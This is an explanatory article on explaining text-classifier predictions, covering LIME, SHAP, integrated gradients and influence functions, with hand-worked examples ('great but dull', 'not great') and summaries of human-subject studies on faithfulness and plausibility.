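# Word highlighting and training-example retrieval as explanations for text classifiers

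## What the two kinds of explanation show, and what people use them for

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort product reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have already labelled. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A modern neural network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why a particular email went to the spam folder.

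Word highlighting and example retrieval are two of several methods researchers have proposed for explaining a single prediction after it is made. Word highlighting scores each input word by its effect on the prediction and marks the highest-scoring words. Example retrieval shows a few labelled training texts connected with the prediction. In *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a set of lecture slides on natural language processing (NLP), Marasović frames the two methods as answers to the questions of which parts of the input and which training examples are responsible for a prediction. Either kind of answer may help a person predict what the classifier will do next or tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it may also do neither.

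### A classifier with two words

Training is easiest to follow on a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a classifier has only two inputs: whether a review contains the word "great" and whether it contains the word "dull". Each input is 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = (weight of "great") × great + (weight of "dull") × dull

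The classifier labels a review positive if its score is above zero and negative if it is below. There is no constant term, so a review with neither word scores 0. The training data are four reviews that people labelled +1 for positive or −1 for negative.

| Review | Text | Label | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "great" | +1 | 0.8 |
| B | "dull" | −1 | −1.4 |
| C | "great but dull" | −1 | −0.6 |
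| D | "great" | +1 | 0.8 |

Training here means choosing the two weights that minimize the sum of squared gaps between score and label, a method called least squares. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives two equations.

3 × (weight of "great") + 1 × (weight of "dull") = 1

1 × (weight of "great") + 2 × (weight of "dull") = −2

On the left, 3 is the number of reviews that contain "great", 2 is the number that contain "dull", and each 1 is the number that contain both. The values on the right are the summed labels of the reviews containing each word. The solution is 0.8 for "great" and −1.4 for "dull". The fit isn't perfect, as the table shows, but the prediction for every training review has the correct sign.

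Now a new review comes in: "great but dull". Its score is 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6, so the classifier labels it negative. Why?

### Two explanations of one score

Word highlighting shows the weights. "Great" contributed +0.8 and "dull" contributed −1.4, so a display might tint "great" lightly in one colour and "dull" more heavily in another. In this model, the two contributions add up exactly to the score. A neural network has no such list of word contributions, so a highlighting method has to estimate them. LIME, the best-known method, does this by fitting a surrogate model, which is simple and usually linear, to imitate the complex classifier near one input.

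Example retrieval returns review C, which has the same two words and which a person labelled negative. Refitting the model without C, on A, B and D alone, gives weights of 1 and −1, so "great but dull" scores exactly 0 instead of below zero. Training again without one example to measure its true effect on a prediction is called leave-one-out retraining. It is too slow to repeat for every example in a large training set, so influence functions estimate the effect instead, and the estimate is called the example's influence score. C is a supporting example because it pushes the model towards the prediction it made. A is an opposing example because the score would fall a little further below zero without it.

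A prediction depends on both the input text and the model's parameters, as Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) point out in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. Highlighting examines the input, while influence functions trace the parameters back to the data that shaped them. The weights don't show why "dull" counts for so much more than "great", and Han and colleagues likewise object that highlighting in general may identify the important words without explaining their importance. Review C, shown alone, doesn't reveal which of its words mattered. Marasović lists this among the drawbacks of influence functions, since a person can look at an influential example and still not know what influence it had.

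C was also an easy pick because its words match the new review exactly. With ten thousand training reviews, somebody has to decide what "connected with the prediction" means. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, list three options. The first ranks the examples by influence score. The second, similarity retrieval, picks the training texts whose words or internal representations are closest to the input. The third is clustering, which can supply prototypes, typical examples that represent a whole group. These methods may return different texts, so a result about one may not apply to the others.

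The two approaches have separate histories. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which scores words by deleting some of them and recording how the output changes. Other researchers had already scored inputs, but LIME worked on any classifier whose outputs one could query. Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Cook and Weisberg were writing about them by 1980. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning with approximations that made the calculation practical. They contrasted their work with LIME and similar methods, which treat the model as fixed, and examined how the training data shaped the model.

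### What people want from an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to help people decide when to trust a classifier. They distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They illustrated the first kind of trust with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

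"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A pattern like this, which predicts the label but has no bearing on the task's meaning, is called an artifact. The accuracy figure did not reveal it, and the classifier would have been useless on posts from other sources.

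Koh and Liang also had developers in mind, and proposed influence functions for debugging models and finding errors in training data. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, divide the uses of highlights into three kinds. A person may want to dispute a decision ("the model wrongly ignored this sentence"). A developer may want to debug the model, and needs to know whether it used the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer may want advice on whether to accept the model's. Advice is the hardest to give, because this person has no answer to check the model's against.

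### Predicting the model, checking it, deciding with it

Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a task. The tasks vary a lot, and the results depend on which one is used.

Participants may have to predict the classifier's output for a given input, with or without an explanation. A model's simulatability is how well people can do this on new inputs. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls this task forward simulation and distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which participants work out how to change an input so that the output changes. In both tasks, the correct answer is the one that matches the model's behavior, even when the model is wrong. When the classifier is wrong, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) gives an explanation credit if it leads a person to guess the same wrong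 class.

Participants may instead have to catch the model's errors. They usually see its answer on the screen and judge whether it is right.

People may also make the final decision themselves, with the model as an adviser. The measure is then how often they are correct, and the risk is overreliance, which means following the model's prediction when it is wrong. In a two-class task where the person sees the prediction, choosing a label is logically equivalent to judging whether the model is right, since rejecting "negative" means choosing "positive". A person can still score well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who always agrees with a model that is right 90% of the time will make 90% of the decisions correctly and catch none of the model's errors.

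People who can predict a classifier's output can't necessarily judge whether it is correct, as the two-word classifier shows. The review "great, never dull" contains both words, so it scores −0.6 and is classified as negative. Anyone who has seen the weights can predict that with certainty, but they also need to be able to read English to know that it is wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an alien who knows no human language. If "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the model's sports category, but not whether the text is really about sports.

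Chen and colleagues prove this formally. If an explanation comes from the model alone, it gives someone who has already seen the prediction no information about the true label, and so none about whether the model erred. It can help people find errors only by prompting them to use what they already know, such as a doctor's knowledge of flu or a newsgroup reader's knowledge that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The premise that the explanation comes from the model alone fits highlighting better than example retrieval, because a retrieved example such as Review C comes with a label that a person gave it, and that label is a small piece of evidence about the task itself. Even the alien could learn something from several retrieved reviews whose human labels all disagreed with the prediction.

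Being able to judge whether a classifier's label is correct does not mean being able to predict which label it will give. Any competent reader can tell that "great, never dull" is praise and reject the label "negative" without knowing how the classifier works. Experiments that test prediction can also mislead, because a participant who ignores the explanation and gives the correct label will match the output of a 90%-accurate model nine times in ten.

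Experiments outside text have shown that two kinds of explanation can serve equally well for predicting an AI's answers but not for making decisions with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content passed a threshold. The explanation was either four photographs of supposedly similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When 183 participants had to predict the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either kind. A separate group made the decision themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, they were still correct 63% of the time with the example photographs but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. Most of this group preferred the ingredient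 lists, so their preferences were a poor guide to which explanation better helped them avoid the AI's mistakes.

In the same experiment, the simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw explanations got 74% of the decisions right, against 68% for those who saw only its recommendations. Those who saw explanations therefore did no better than they would have by agreeing with the AI on every question.

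In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested something closer to the two-word classifier. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, and some of them could see its weights. People who saw a model with two visible weights predicted its output best, but they followed it no more closely than people who had an eight-input model with its workings hidden. When the model badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the error less than people who couldn't. That difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment that flagged the odd apartments in a line of text, which suggests that the extra detail had kept people from noticing what was unusual about them. Neither experiment tested highlighted words or examples chosen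 by influence, so they don't show how well those work, but they are good reason not to assume that a result on one task holds for another.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

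Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution gives a good example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. An invented film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it was disappointingly short. A classifier labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed", which looks sensible. The real cause is the word "Iran", which the classifier has come to associate with negative reviews. Changing it to "Hawaii" flips the prediction to positive. One component picks the highlight and passes only that word to a second component, which produces the label, so the highlight counts as faithful by a common technical standard. Jacovi and Goldberg use the case to argue that this standard is too weak. By contrast, the "Posting" highlights looked absurd but were valuable because they exposed what the classifier was using.

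An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a deliberately absurd system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

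Prediction tasks look like a better test. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) argues that forward and counterfactual simulation can test faithfulness rigorously, whereas trials in real use don't measure it directly. But the punctuation system could still pass a forward simulation test. In a two-class task, a reader who can tell the right label herself needs only to check for highlighted commas, which mean the model gave the other label. She would predict the model's output perfectly from explanations that are pure noise. The highlights would not help her work out which word to delete to change the output.

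## LIME: scoring words by deleting them

A neural network has no list of word weights to display, so LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates a weight for each word by deleting words and running the classifier again. "Model-agnostic" means the same procedure works on a neural network, a random forest or a paid service whose internals are secret.

### The procedure

For text, the algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues published runs as follows.

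1. List the distinct words of the text and write a 1 beside each. In a variant of the text, a 0 means that the word is gone, along with any repeats of it.
2. Make a variant by choosing at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the classifier on the variant and record the probability of the class that needs explaining.
4. Give the variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
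5. After a few thousand variants, fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the 1s and 0s, using no more than K words.
6. Highlight those K words. The colour shows the sign of each coefficient, and a bar chart or the strength of the colour shows its size.

A text with 20 distinct words has more than a million variants, so LIME samples them. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees.

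In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = sum over variants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for variant z, g(z) is the surrogate's estimate of it, and π(z) is the variant's weight. L is therefore a weighted sum of squared errors. Ω penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then set the coefficients by least squares.

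The weight comes from a formula called the kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original text x and the variant, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. For text, D is the cosine distance between their lists of 1s and 0s. If the original has M distinct words and the variant keeps k of them, D = 1 − √(k/M), so a variant that has lost half its words is at distance 0.29. That variant gets a weight of 0.86 with σ = 0.75, but only 0.25 with σ = 0.25. The choice of σ therefore determines which variants count as near the original, and no theory fixes that choice.

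Other details of LIME vary too, so two studies that both report using it may not have run the same calculation. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* lists the public LIME package's defaults in an appendix. For explanations of more than six words, the package replaces the lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, and then keeps the K highest-scoring words.

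Two runs on the same text may also disagree, because the variants are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users of LIME should not overlook this uncertainty. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured how quickly the rankings settle as variants are added, using a small language model as the classifier. Over ten texts, LIME's word ranking from 128 variants had an average correlation of 0.62 with its ranking from 1,024. With 512 variants the correlation was 0.79, so some words were still changing rank.

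### "Not great"

A two-word text has only four variants, which makes it possible to do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Weight if closeness counts |
|---|---|---|
| "not great" | 0.1 | 1 |
| "great" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The classifier handles the negation correctly and calls "not great" negative. The weights in the last column come from a simple invented kernel that halves the weight for every deleted word. Three reasonable methods then produce three different explanations:

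| Method | Score of "great" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, all four texts weighted equally | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Linear fit, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Deleting one word at a time from the full text | −0.2 | −0.8 |

All of them rank "not" as the most important word and count it against "positive". But a display that tints positive words green and negative words red would show "great" in pale green, no colour or pale red, depending on which one it used.

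The cause is that "great" has two effects. If "not" is absent, adding "great" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. If "not" is present, adding "great" lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1, a change of −0.2. A linear surrogate has room for only one number per word, so it has to average the two. Write w for the share of the average that goes to the case where "not" is present. Then

score of "great" = 0.4 − 0.6w

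The equally weighted fit has w = 1/2. With the closeness weights, the two texts containing "not" have 1.5 of the total weight of 2.25, so w = 2/3, where the score crosses zero. Deleting one word at a time compares only texts that contain "not", so w = 1. The score of "not" is calculated the same way and equals −0.2 − 0.6w.

All of these scores are computed correctly. −0.2 is probably the better score for someone who wants to know what "great" did in this text, but it would mislead anyone asking how the classifier generally treats the word. However, the highlighting doesn't show which value of w was used.

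The linear fits are also inexact. For the full text, the classifier returned 0.1, but the equally weighted surrogate predicts 0.25 and the other predicts 0.17. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful sparse linear model if the classifier is far from linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled variants and showing it to the user.

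### SHAP and the gradient methods

SHAP starts from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat words as the players and the classifier's output as the payout. A word's score is the average change in output when it joins the text, taken over every order in which one could add the words. For "not great" there are two orders. "Great" adds 0.4 if it comes first and −0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +0.1, and that of "not" is −0.5. In general, for a text of M words,

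score of word i = sum over sets S of other words of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of words in the set. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each word one number and add the numbers up, only this formula has three properties. The scores plus the output for the empty text add up to the actual output (here 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1). Absent words score zero. And if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much in every context, its score doesn't fall. They also show that LIME's own regression will return Shapley values if one drops the penalty Ω and uses a different kernel. That version, KernelSHAP, gives a variant with k of M words the weight

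(M − 1) / [(number of ways to choose k words from M) × k × (M − k)]

In a ten-word text, variants with one word left or one word deleted get a weight of 0.1, and variants with five words left get 0.0014. The full and empty texts get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's kernel, by contrast, favours only nearly complete texts. (An equally weighted fit matches the Shapley values for "not great" because the text has just two words, but it generally won't with three or more.) The proof is a good reason to choose Shapley values if one wants those properties, but it doesn't settle what it means for a word to be missing. Lundberg and Lee average over plausible values of the missing inputs, whereas Delaunay's version of KernelSHAP for text deletes words, as LIME does.

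Gradient times input requires access to the network's internals. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each number changes. A word's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its gradient. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME takes thousands of queries. However, the gradient measures the slope at only one point. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when a classifier is very confident, its gradient is close to zero, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

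Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, addresses this by adding up slopes along a path. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as a list of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

score = (input − baseline) × integral from α = 0 to 1 of the gradient at baseline + α (input − baseline)

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. To compare the two gradient methods on "not great", suppose that words can be partly present and that the output is 0.5 + 0.4g − 0.2n − 0.6gn, where g is the strength of "great" and n is the strength of "not". This formula reproduces all four probabilities in the table. At full strength, the slope for "great" is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so gradient times input gives the same score as deleting one word at a time. As both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, the slope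 falls from 0.4 to −0.2 and averages +0.1, so integrated gradients gives the same score as the Shapley value. Real networks are more complicated than this formula, but both kinds of disagreement still come from the choice between scoring a word in one context and scoring it across many.

On a purely linear model, the choice of method doesn't matter. With the empty text as the baseline and no penalty on the size of the coefficients, all these methods would return +0.8 for "great" and −1.4 for "dull" in the two-word classifier. On a neural network, several methods can agree and still be wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found this for features inside a small language model, GPT-2. On a nonlinear sentiment model, the rankings produced by SHAP, gradient times input and integrated gradients correlated with one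 another at 0.42 to 0.80, but at most 0.28 with the size of the effect when the researchers altered each feature. Those features were internal patterns of activity, not words, so the figures don't apply to word highlights, but agreement between highlighting methods doesn't show that they are right either.

These methods all still give one number per word, so they can't show that "not" and "great" have a combined effect. One remedy is to delete the whole phrase at once. This raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.5, so "not great" gets a score of −0.4. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group words as they like and then runs KernelSHAP on the groups. Four machine-learning practitioners compared explanations that other people had made with the tool against two automatic groupings, and picked the human-made ones as most helpful 64% of the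 time. The study was small and measured preferences; it didn't test whether the preferred groupings helped anyone predict the model's output.

### Testing highlights by deleting them

How could anyone check whether a set of highlights is faithful? Nobody has a list of the words that truly determined a neural network's output. The usual answer is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the output moves. DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark, a collection of datasets for testing explanations, defined two scores for this:

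comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability of the class that the model predicted. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower p sharply, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should leave p almost unchanged. For "not great" the prediction is "negative", with probability 0.9. Highlighting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Highlighting "great" gives 0.2 and 0.8, so "not" is clearly the better highlight on both measures. The test does not show whether "great" should be green or red, though, because all the methods rank "not" first.

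Delaunay ran these tests on language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. LIME suits such models because each variant takes one fast query. KernelSHAP with 512 variants took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per text on the fast models, compared with several minutes or more on a model that writes out its answer. The table shows how the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Delaunay averaged each score over highlights of different lengths, from 1% to 50% of the words.

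| Method | Comprehensiveness, words deleted | Sufficiency, words deleted | Comprehensiveness, words replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

LIME and KernelSHAP perform almost equally well here, and all the methods do far better than chance. The choice of kernel therefore seems to matter less on ordinary text than the theory might suggest.

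A more precise test uses a classifier whose reasons are known in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. Delaunay planted rules in the instructions to several language models, such as an order to mark a routine medical note as urgent if it contained "velvet" or "cobalt". If the note contains both words, deleting either one has almost no effect on the model's output, because the other still triggers the rule.

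In 28 tests of this kind, on models that followed the rule, deleting one word at a time ranked the planted words in the top two places 71% of the time. LIME did so 89% of the time, and KernelSHAP did so every time. With three interchangeable trigger words, LIME's success rate fell to 57%, below the 64% for deleting one word at a time, while KernelSHAP's stayed at 100%. The difference is probably due to the kernels. A trigger word only affects the prediction in variants where the other triggers are gone, and these tend to be heavily cut texts, to which LIME gives little weight. When a rule required both words, all the methods almost always found them. Real reviews often contain redundant words ("dull, slow and boring"), so a word that LIME leaves unmarked may still be enough to produce the prediction by itself.

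### Texts that nobody would write

A more basic problem with deletion is that it produces text unlike the sentences the classifier learned from. Removing two words from "The movie was bad", for example, leaves "movie bad", and the classifier's output on such text may be erratic. If the probability falls, the classifier may have lost a piece of evidence, or it may be reacting to the broken text. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests also delete words, so they may agree with LIME's scores only because both are affected by broken text.

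Some evidence supports this worry. In Delaunay's table, deleting random words lowered the prediction by 0.20 on average, while replacing random words with a placeholder lowered it by 0.30. Both removed the same information, so the placeholder itself must have disturbed the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* compared ordinary sentiment classifiers with classifiers that had also trained on texts with words removed, so that broken text was familiar to them. Accuracy barely differed (92.9% against 92.4%), but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 46 points and its sufficiency worsened from 2 to 6. Some of LIME's apparent faithfulness on the ordinary classifier therefore probably came from that classifier's unfamiliarity with broken text. LIME still did fairly well on the retrained classifier, since the best possible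 highlights, found by trying every combination of words in short sentences, scored 49 for comprehensiveness and 3 for sufficiency.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the texts instead. It chooses which words to remove, as LIME does, but then has a large language model fill the gaps so that every variant is a fluent sentence. Half of the replacements should keep the predicted label and half should push towards a different one. The other words must stay exactly the same. Earlier methods let the language model paraphrase the whole sentence, which changed so much at once that nobody could tell which change affected the output. LIME-LLM uses only 20 variants per text, all generated in a single request.

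The researchers tested LIME on 150 short texts that a BERT classifier, a widely used neural network for language, had labelled correctly. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score below is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

| Method | Movie-review sentiment | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
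| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The large gain in "fidelity" that Mihaila and colleagues report is a gain in plausibility, because their test measures whether the highlights match what people would mark. In the film review that Jacovi and Goldberg invented, a highlight on "Iran" would fail this test even though that word caused the prediction. The method may also have an unfair advantage, since it deliberately masks strong sentiment words more often, and the researchers tuned its prompts on examples with the important words marked. Assumptions about which words should matter therefore influence the explanation before the classifier is run on any variants.

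LIME's scores in this table are also odd. A score of 0.255 means LIME usually ranked the marked words below the unmarked ones. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but a lack of signal would produce a score near 0.5. SHAP also deletes words and scored 0.544, so deletion alone can't explain LIME's low score.

Filling gaps also changes what the score means. A language model might replace "great" in "not great" with "bad" or "expensive", and the score of "great" then depends on which replacement the model considers more probable. Fluent variants address the objection about strange text, but we don't yet know whether they make highlights more faithful. Delaunay's results give a small reason not to use agreement with human marks as a measure of faithfulness. On the sentence-pair task, deleting one word at a time agreed slightly better with the words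 people marked than LIME or KernelSHAP did, even though it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

### What people did with LIME's highlights

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people, using the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of the words that wouldn't generalize, such as those in message headers. On held-out posts from the same newsgroups, the original classifier was 94.0% accurate and the cleaned one 88.6%. They then collected 819 web pages on each side from other sources. On these, the original classifier was only 57.3% accurate and the cleaned one 69.0%, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the one that did worse on the new pages.

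Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but weren't machine-learning experts, then had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. They saw six documents with up to six highlighted words for each classifier, side by side. The highlights came from either LIME or a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction flips. The researchers chose the documents either at random or with a procedure that looks for explanations covering many important words with little repetition. Each condition had 100 people. In every condition, most people identified the better classifier. LIME did better than the greedy method, and using the procedure to choose documents helped a good deal.

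In a further experiment, workers tried to repair the bad classifier. Each saw ten documents with ten highlighted words per document and marked the words the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the result to new workers. Ten people worked in the first round, and each resulting classifier went to five new people in each of the next two rounds, so the third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With the carefully chosen documents, people removed about 200 words along each path from the first round to the third, and 174 of those words were each picked by at least half of the users.

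These results are encouraging for a developer looking for artifacts. Both experiments fit Chen and colleagues' argument, since the workers had to draw on what they already knew about religion. But no group read the documents without highlights, so it's impossible to tell how much of the success came from the highlighting. The artifacts were also unusually blatant. The participants were judging or repairing a whole classifier, and didn't have to predict its output on a new text or decide whether a particular prediction was wrong.

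A smaller experiment in the same paper did compare people before and after they saw LIME's explanations, though with images. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier at first, and 3 still did after seeing which parts of each picture LIME had picked out. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

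### Reading the colours

All of this assumes that people read darker words as more important. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded in a different strength of colour, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, participants rated "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don". The researchers assigned the shading at random, rather than taking it from LIME or any model, so that they could separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word.

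In 7,500 ratings, the colour mattered, but so did features unrelated to the explanation. People rated short words lower than long ones with the same shading, perhaps because a long word makes a bigger patch of colour. They gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong sentiment. Capital letters and a word's position also had an effect. Word length had an effect again when Schuff and colleagues used real scores from integrated gradients, and in a German study about fact checking. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) adds the surrounding words to the list of influences.

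In "not great", "not" has the larger score under every method, but readers like these would tend to overrate "great" because it is longer and carries the obvious sentiment. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings also reduced some of the distortion, including the drift in people's ratings during the experiment.

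## Influence functions: tracing a prediction to training examples

Retraining the two-word classifier without review C raised the score of "great but dull" from −0.6 to 0. Influence functions estimate such a change from the finished model, without retraining it. But the calculation describes the effect of a very small change to the training data, and leaving out a whole review may not be small.

### Giving one example a little more weight

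Koh and Liang begin with what training does. It picks the parameters, written θ, that minimize the average loss over n training examples, where the loss L measures how badly the model does on one example. Now give one example, z, some extra weight ε and train again:

minimize (1/n) × sum of L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, while setting it to −1/n removes z by cancelling its share of the average. The influence function is the rate at which the solution changes with ε at ε = 0.

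To find that rate, think of the average loss as a valley with the fitted parameters at the bottom. The ground there is level because the slopes that the training examples contribute cancel out. Extra weight on z tilts the ground by ε times the gradient of z's loss, ∇L(z), and the parameters have to move until the slopes cancel again. How far they move depends on how fast the slope changes along the way, which is what the Hessian, H, records. It is a square table with a row and a column for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes when another parameter moves. A small move Δ changes the slope by about H × Δ, so

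H × Δ + ε × ∇L(z) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The inverse, H⁻¹, undoes multiplication by H. With a single parameter, it is 1 divided by the curvature of the valley, so the parameter moves far in a shallow valley and hardly at all in a steep one. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. One example can easily shift the model in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains.

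Finally, a shift in the parameters shifts the output. If f is the output on the text that needs explaining, then

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is the change in f per unit of extra weight. Multiplying it by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z.

The sign is easy to get wrong because researchers use different conventions. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on the test example, so a negative value means that z helped. Han and colleagues flip the sign, so a positive score marks a training example whose removal would lower the model's confidence. They also compute the loss against the predicted label, while Koh and Liang use the true label. If a two-class model is wrong, the examples that "helped" in Koh and Liang's sense pushed towards the correct label, and so against the prediction. The terms "supporting"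 and "opposing" avoid this confusion because they always refer to the model's prediction.

### The four reviews

For the two-word classifier, the loss here is half the squared error, summed over the four reviews rather than averaged. Setting ε = 1 therefore adds a second copy of a review, and ε = −1 removes the review. The Hessian contains the coefficients on the left of the two training equations, so its rows are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6).

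Review C scores −0.6 and its label is −1, so its error is +0.4. It contains both words, so its gradient is (0.4, 0.4). Multiplying by the inverse gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "great" and −0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "dull". Because the formula has a minus sign, a second copy of C would lower the two weights by these amounts. The new review contains both words, so its score would fall by their sum, 0.24.

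| Review | Text | Error | Effect on "great" | Effect on "dull" | Effect on the new review's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "great" | −0.2 | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| B | "dull" | −0.4 | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| C | "great but dull" | +0.4 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| D | "great" | −0.2 | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

C supports the negative prediction, and the other three examples oppose it. The last column sums to zero, as it always does when training has reached a minimum of the loss and the loss has no extra penalty terms. Even a very confident prediction from such a model therefore has opposing examples, unless no example has any influence.

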